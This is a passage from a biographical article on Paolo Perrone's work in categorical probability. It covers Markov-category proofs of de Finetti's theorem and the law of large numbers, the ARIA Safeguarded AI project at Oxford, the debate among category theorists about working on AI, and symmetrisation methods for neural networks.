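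Moss and Perrone compare the approach with geometry, where one can argue from Euclid's axioms or calculate with coordinates. For a talk at Imperial College London, Perrone compared it with programming in Python, which does not require programmers to manage the computer's memory. Similarly, users of Markov categories can write rigorous proofs without knowing any measure theory.

Someone still has to check that the axioms hold. For de Finetti's theorem, Fritz and colleagues checked them for standard Borel spaces, which include finite sets, the real line and most other spaces that statisticians use. They relied on existing theorems of measure theory, including Kolmogorov's extension theorem, which builds the distribution of an infinite sequence from those of its finite parts. Moss and Perrone also needed measure theory to show that the invariant sets of a system have the properties their proof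 requires, and their theorem applies only to spaces where suitable conditional distributions exist.

Once mathematicians have checked a fact, such as that standard Borel spaces have conditional probabilities, they can use it in every later proof. The abstract proofs can also remove unnecessary assumptions. The proof with Moss, for example, works however large the collection of transformations acting on the system is, and it avoids the limiting arguments of traditional proofs.

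At first, the benefit of covering many settings with one proof was mostly potential. In 2021 Fritz, Gonda and Perrone expected other categories to meet their requirements for de Finetti's theorem, but they knew of none where the result would be new. They also hoped to prove harder theorems, such as the Aldous–Hoover theorem, which extends de Finetti's to arrays and is closely linked to random graphs. Fritz, Gonda and three others have since proved that theorem with Markov categories, according to the survey of the field on nLab, a wiki for category theory. Fritz and Antonio Lorenzin adapted the framework to prove a quantum version of de Finetti's theorem.

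Most of the survey's entries still concern theorems that probabilists already knew. One exception, which Perrone published in 2023 with Fritz, Gonda, Lorenzin and Dario Stein, concerns kernels that have the same effect whether applied once or twice. nLab lists this result as new to measure theory itself.

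## The Safeguarded AI project, public statements on AI and present role (2024 to 2026)

On 1 October 2024 Staton's group began a project on using categorical probability for AI safety. The University of Oxford's *Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI* page gives 30 September 2026 as the end date and lists Perrone as one of eight researchers. Its funding came from Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) on mathematical guarantees for AI systems.

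ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It would rely on a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings in which an AI system acts. A safety specification would state what must not happen, or set a limit on how likely it may be. A proof certificate, which a computer can check quickly, would show that the system meets the specification.

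Staton's project belonged to the theory strand. On its *Safeguarded AI* page for that strand, ARIA asked researchers to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write all of these. It wanted a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation.

### Bounds on unsafe behaviour

The project had three aims for its first year. One concerned imprecise probability, which describes uncertainty by a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. Suppose an AI system controls the pumps of a water tank, and engineers know only that the chance of an overflow in any hour is between 0.1% and 0.3%. Even if the hourly chance varies within that range, the chance of at least one overflow in a day is between 1 − 0.999²⁴ ≈ 2.4% and 1 − 0.997²⁴ ≈ 7.0%. The engineers can therefore guarantee that the daily risk is below 10%, but not that it is below 5%.

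Another aim was to model the world with stochastic dynamical systems, whose state changes at random over time. For the tank, the state could be the water level, and a Markov kernel would assign to each level a probability distribution over levels an hour later. Composing the kernel with itself gives the distribution after two hours. The engineers could then calculate the hourly risk from the water level instead of assuming it.

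Both were to be based on semantic version control. Ordinary version control records which lines of a file have changed, while semantic version control also records what the changes mean. If an engineer renames a variable in the tank model, the bounds stay the same. If a better pump lowers the hourly maximum to 0.2%, the daily maximum falls to about 4.7%, and the engineers can guarantee the 5% limit.

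Imprecise probability is hard to fit into a Markov category. Suppose a controller tosses a fair coin to decide which of two valves to open, and one of them is jammed, but nobody can put a probability on which. The controller picks the jammed valve with probability exactly ½ if the fault cannot depend on the coin, but the probability could be anything from 0 to 1 if it can. The usual monad for sets of distributions gives ½ when the fault comes before the toss and the full range when it comes after, even if the toss has no influence on the fault. The monad is therefore not commutative, whereas in a Markov category the order of two unconnected processes makes no difference.

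Staton and Jack Liell-Cock, another member of the project team, proposed a solution in *Compositional imprecise probability* (2025). They used graded monads, which attach a label to each formal expression and combine the labels when flattening nested expressions. Perrone had pointed out in 2019 that the lists behind the Kantorovich monad work this way, with length as the label, so three lists of two entries flatten to one list of six. For imprecise probability, the labels can record which unknown choices an expression depends on, so that the jammed valve remains the same unknown wherever it appears. The paper came out a few months after the project began, so much of the work probably predates the project. Which part of the project Perrone worked on is unconfirmed.

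### A change of course at ARIA

In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to invest in specialised AI systems that would use the programme's mathematical tools, and decided to broaden the tools instead. It then cancelled a second round of funding for applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than it had projected. The original plan had also allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considered false.

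The plan, as revised in May 2026, is to build open-source tools that let fleets of AI agents produce software and other designs, along with proofs that the designs are correct. ARIA is also putting £22m into eight projects to test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in actual use.

Nora Ammann succeeded David Dalrymple as programme director before the May revision. ARIA announced at the time that contracts, funding and objectives for the tooling strand, which includes the theory projects, would not change. In August 2026 ARIA still listed Staton's project as active, although several other theory projects had closed.

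### Doubts about category theorists in AI

The programme had by then drawn many category theorists into AI, and not all of their colleagues were pleased. In *Category Theorists in AI*, posted on the blog that had carried Perrone's 2019 post, the mathematician John Baez (2025) listed Staton's project and its team, including Perrone, among those with ARIA funding. Baez wrote that applied category theorists were "flocking to AI, because that's where the money is", and gave as one reason for avoiding the subject that AI was mainly making rich and powerful people richer and more powerful. Many of these researchers were friends of Baez, who wondered how working on AI would affect them.

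Baez cited Symbolica as a warning. The start-up raised $30 million after a group of researchers proposed a new direction based on category theory. Its founder hired several category theorists but was never fully convinced by their approach, and later fired some of them.

Baez was less critical of ARIA. In the comments, he welcomed the UK's decision to fund safeguarded AI and thought good mathematicians would improve its chances, but he was pessimistic overall because safety seemed to matter less to developers than speed. ARIA later said it changed course because AI had advanced faster than ARIA had planned for, which fits that concern.

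Another mathematician, Tom Leinster, was suspicious of ARIA itself because of its management jargon and its apparent links to the military and intelligence world. He asked David Corfield, a philosopher with a project in the theory strand, what working with the agency was like. Corfield replied that it had mostly been "great fun" to discuss ideas with so many category theorists, that nothing had given cause for suspicion, and that the programme's goal was ambitious and worthy. His reply is first-hand evidence about the working atmosphere, but ARIA was paying him, and he did not address Baez's question of who benefits from AI.

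### The law of large numbers

Perrone's own publications from these years are mainly about the foundations of probability. *Empirical Measures and Strong Laws of Large Numbers in Categorical Probability* (Fritz, Gonda and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest result, which answers the 2019 blog post's question of whether category theory can express the law of large numbers. Perrone and four co-authors submitted the paper in June 2025, and it appeared in a journal in May 2026. It lists Staton's BLaSt grant as the source of Perrone's funding. Of the five, only Antonio Lorenzin acknowledged support from Safeguarded AI.

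The law is about a limit, but the axioms of a Markov category do not involve limits. Fritz and colleagues therefore added a new arrow, rather than a notion of convergence between arrows. The new arrow takes an infinite sequence as input and returns one random entry, drawn according to the long-run frequencies. Given the sequence that repeats heads, heads, heads, tails forever, it returns heads with probability ¾.

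Some sequences have no long-run frequencies. For example, if zeros and ones alternate in blocks, each as long as everything before it, the share of zeros keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. In the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, each number has a long-run frequency of zero, so these frequencies can't be probabilities, which must add up to 1.

Fritz and colleagues therefore leave the arrow undefined for such sequences. This required a more general framework, quasi-Markov categories, in which arrows may be partial. Every bounded sequence can be given an artificial limit, but the theorems would then no longer give ordinary convergence.

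Frequencies cause a further problem for real numbers. If all the entries of a sequence are different, each has a frequency of zero, but the set of entries has a frequency of 1. No probability distribution can assign these values when the elements of the set can be listed. Fritz and colleagues solved this by requiring the frequencies to match the distribution only on intervals.

The new arrow must satisfy two axioms. The first is that rearranging finitely many entries of the sequence does not change the output's distribution. The second, empirical adequacy, is that drawing repeatedly from the frequencies of an exchangeable sequence produces a new sequence with the same distribution as the original. With the pocket of coins, for example, the original flips are either all heads or about half heads. Drawing from their frequencies gives all heads in the first case and fair flips in the second,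 so the new sequence has the same distribution as the original flips.

De Finetti's theorem follows almost immediately. Whatever the original sequence's frequencies are, the new entries are independent draws from them, so the new sequence is a mixture of independent draws. The original sequence has the same distribution, so it is also such a mixture.

The axiom also leads to the law of large numbers. If a coin with probability q of heads is flipped forever, the long-run share of heads, F, could in principle be random. One new entry is heads with probability F, so the axiom makes the average of F equal to q. Two new entries are both heads with probability F², and two of the original flips are both heads with probability q², so the average of F² is q². The variance of F is the average of F² minus the square of the average of F, which is q² − q² = 0, so F equals q with probability 1.

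Fritz and colleagues proved abstract versions of de Finetti's theorem, the strong law of large numbers and the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem. The Glivenko–Cantelli theorem concerns the gap between the share of independent draws of a real number that fall at or below a threshold and the probability of such a draw. It states that the largest gap over all thresholds shrinks to zero as the number of draws grows. In ordinary probability, the strong law of large numbers applies to variables with a finite expected absolute value. On the real line, this is the condition Fritz and Perrone had imposed on distributions in the Kantorovich monad.

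Fritz and colleagues still need measure theory, much of it in appendices, but they believe their joint proof of the three theorems is short compared with the traditional ones. They also expect the new arrow to help with ergodic theorems, which concern long-run averages in dynamical systems.

Perrone had also worked on convergence with Ruben Van Belle, another member of the safe AI team. Brasenose College's *Dr Ruben Van Belle* page lists their joint paper on martingales, which are sequences of random values whose expected next value, given the past, equals the current one.

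### Conditional probability and descent

Perrone returned to partial evaluations in *Categorical Algebra of Conditional Probability* (2025), written with Mika Bohinen, also of Oxford. They showed that two useful properties of probability monads follow from the existence of conditional probabilities.

The first property lets one join distributions that agree where they overlap. Suppose one table gives the joint probabilities of rain and heavy traffic, another gives those of rain and high umbrella sales, and the chance of rain is 30% in both. There is always a joint distribution of all three that matches both tables. One such distribution makes traffic and sales independent given whether it rains, but others may also fit.

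The second property makes it possible to combine two partial evaluations into one. Perrone and three co-authors had established both properties for distributions on finitely many points. Bohinen and Perrone extended them to all distributions on standard Borel spaces.

They also revisited statistical experiments whose result is fully determined by the unknown outcome. For example, if someone rolls a die and reveals only whether the number is odd or even, the distribution of the roll splits into an equal mixture of two parts, one uniform on 1, 3 and 5 and the other uniform on 2, 4 and 6. This is the coarsest split that still separates the two announcements, while a split into the six single faces would be finer. Bohinen and Perrone proved that this property characterises the split in general, which gives a definition that does not require conditional probabilities to exist.

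The example treats 1, 3 and 5 as the same because the announcement does not distinguish them. Mathematicians in many fields form new objects by treating different elements as the same. For instance, joining the two ends of an interval gives a circle. Descent theory studies how data on the original object can determine data on the new one. Bohinen and Perrone noted the resemblance to descent theory and left it for later work.

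Perrone gave a talk on descent in probability theory in Oxford on 16 October 2025. In the abstract, on the Topos Institute's *Descent in Probability Theory* (2025) page, he proposed a descent theory for probability that would bring together which questions an observation can answer, how to condition on it, and how to compare distributions by their spread. The proposed theory differs from classical descent theory in places because random variables can be correlated. He also gave the talk in a seminar series at the University of Milan.

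Apart from the journal version of the law of large numbers, no paper by Perrone from 2026 is confirmed.

### Symmetry and generative AI

Perrone's confirmed public remarks on AI are few and technical. In the abstract of the March 2024 talk for LUCI Lab, Perrone named recent advances in machine learning as one reason probability matters, alongside medicine and finance. The talk's main example was de Finetti's theorem. Perrone also offered to discuss, "given time and interest", how random systems with symmetries relate to generative AI. A lecture on that subject at MIT in November 2024, with the Oxford statistician Rob Cornish, is unconfirmed.

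Cornish's own research shows the connection. If a neural network marks the outline of a cat in a photograph, moving the cat to the left should move the outline by the same amount. Such a network f is equivariant, meaning that f(g · x) = g · f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in a given family, such as shifts or rotations.

Engineers can build the symmetry into each layer of the network, but must design the layers separately for each case. The alternative is symmetrisation, which turns any network into an equivariant one. To make a network ignore the order of its inputs, for example, one could average its outputs over all possible orders, but even ten inputs have more than 3.6 million orders.

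A method that needs less computation moves each input to a standard position before passing it to the network. Suppose a network predicts the position of a third object on a line from those of two others, at 3 and 7. Subtracting their mean, 5, gives −2 and 2. If the network then predicts 1, adding back the 5 gives 6. If the objects are instead at 13 and 17, their mean is 15, so the network again receives −2 and 2 and predicts 1, and the final prediction is 16. Shifting the inputs by 10 therefore shifts the final prediction by 10, whatever function the network computes.

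Cornish (2025) extended this to networks with random outputs in *Stochastic Neural Network Symmetrisation in Markov Categories*, the slides for a September 2025 talk. The transformation that moves the input to a standard position may also be random. One draws the transformation, applies the network to the moved input and then moves the output back. Cornish derived the method in an arbitrary Markov category with a family of symmetries. For ordinary functions, the derivation gives the method that subtracts the mean, and for Markov kernels it gives a new method.

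Cornish and colleagues used the random version in a diffusion model, a type of generative AI that starts from noise and removes it step by step. Their model generates molecules, for which orientation should make no difference. It performed better than a standard model with the symmetry built into its layers, and at least as well as more sophisticated ones. Cornish concluded that Markov categories can lead to new AI methods as well as simpler accounts of old ones. The experiment supports this, since Cornish reported finding the method through Markov categories, although someone could presumably have found it without them.

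Perrone has made no known public statement on AI risk, alignment or governance. The ARIA grant is not evidence of his views on these subjects, since researchers join funded projects for many reasons.

### Present role

Perrone's last confirmed post is research associate in Oxford's Department of Computer Science. The University of Oxford still gave that title on the project's page in August 2026, and the paper on the law of large numbers, published in May 2026, lists the same affiliation. Funding for BLaSt was due to end in September 2025 and for the safe AI project in September 2026. No extension or new post is confirmed, so it is uncertain whether Perrone was still at Oxford in December 2026.
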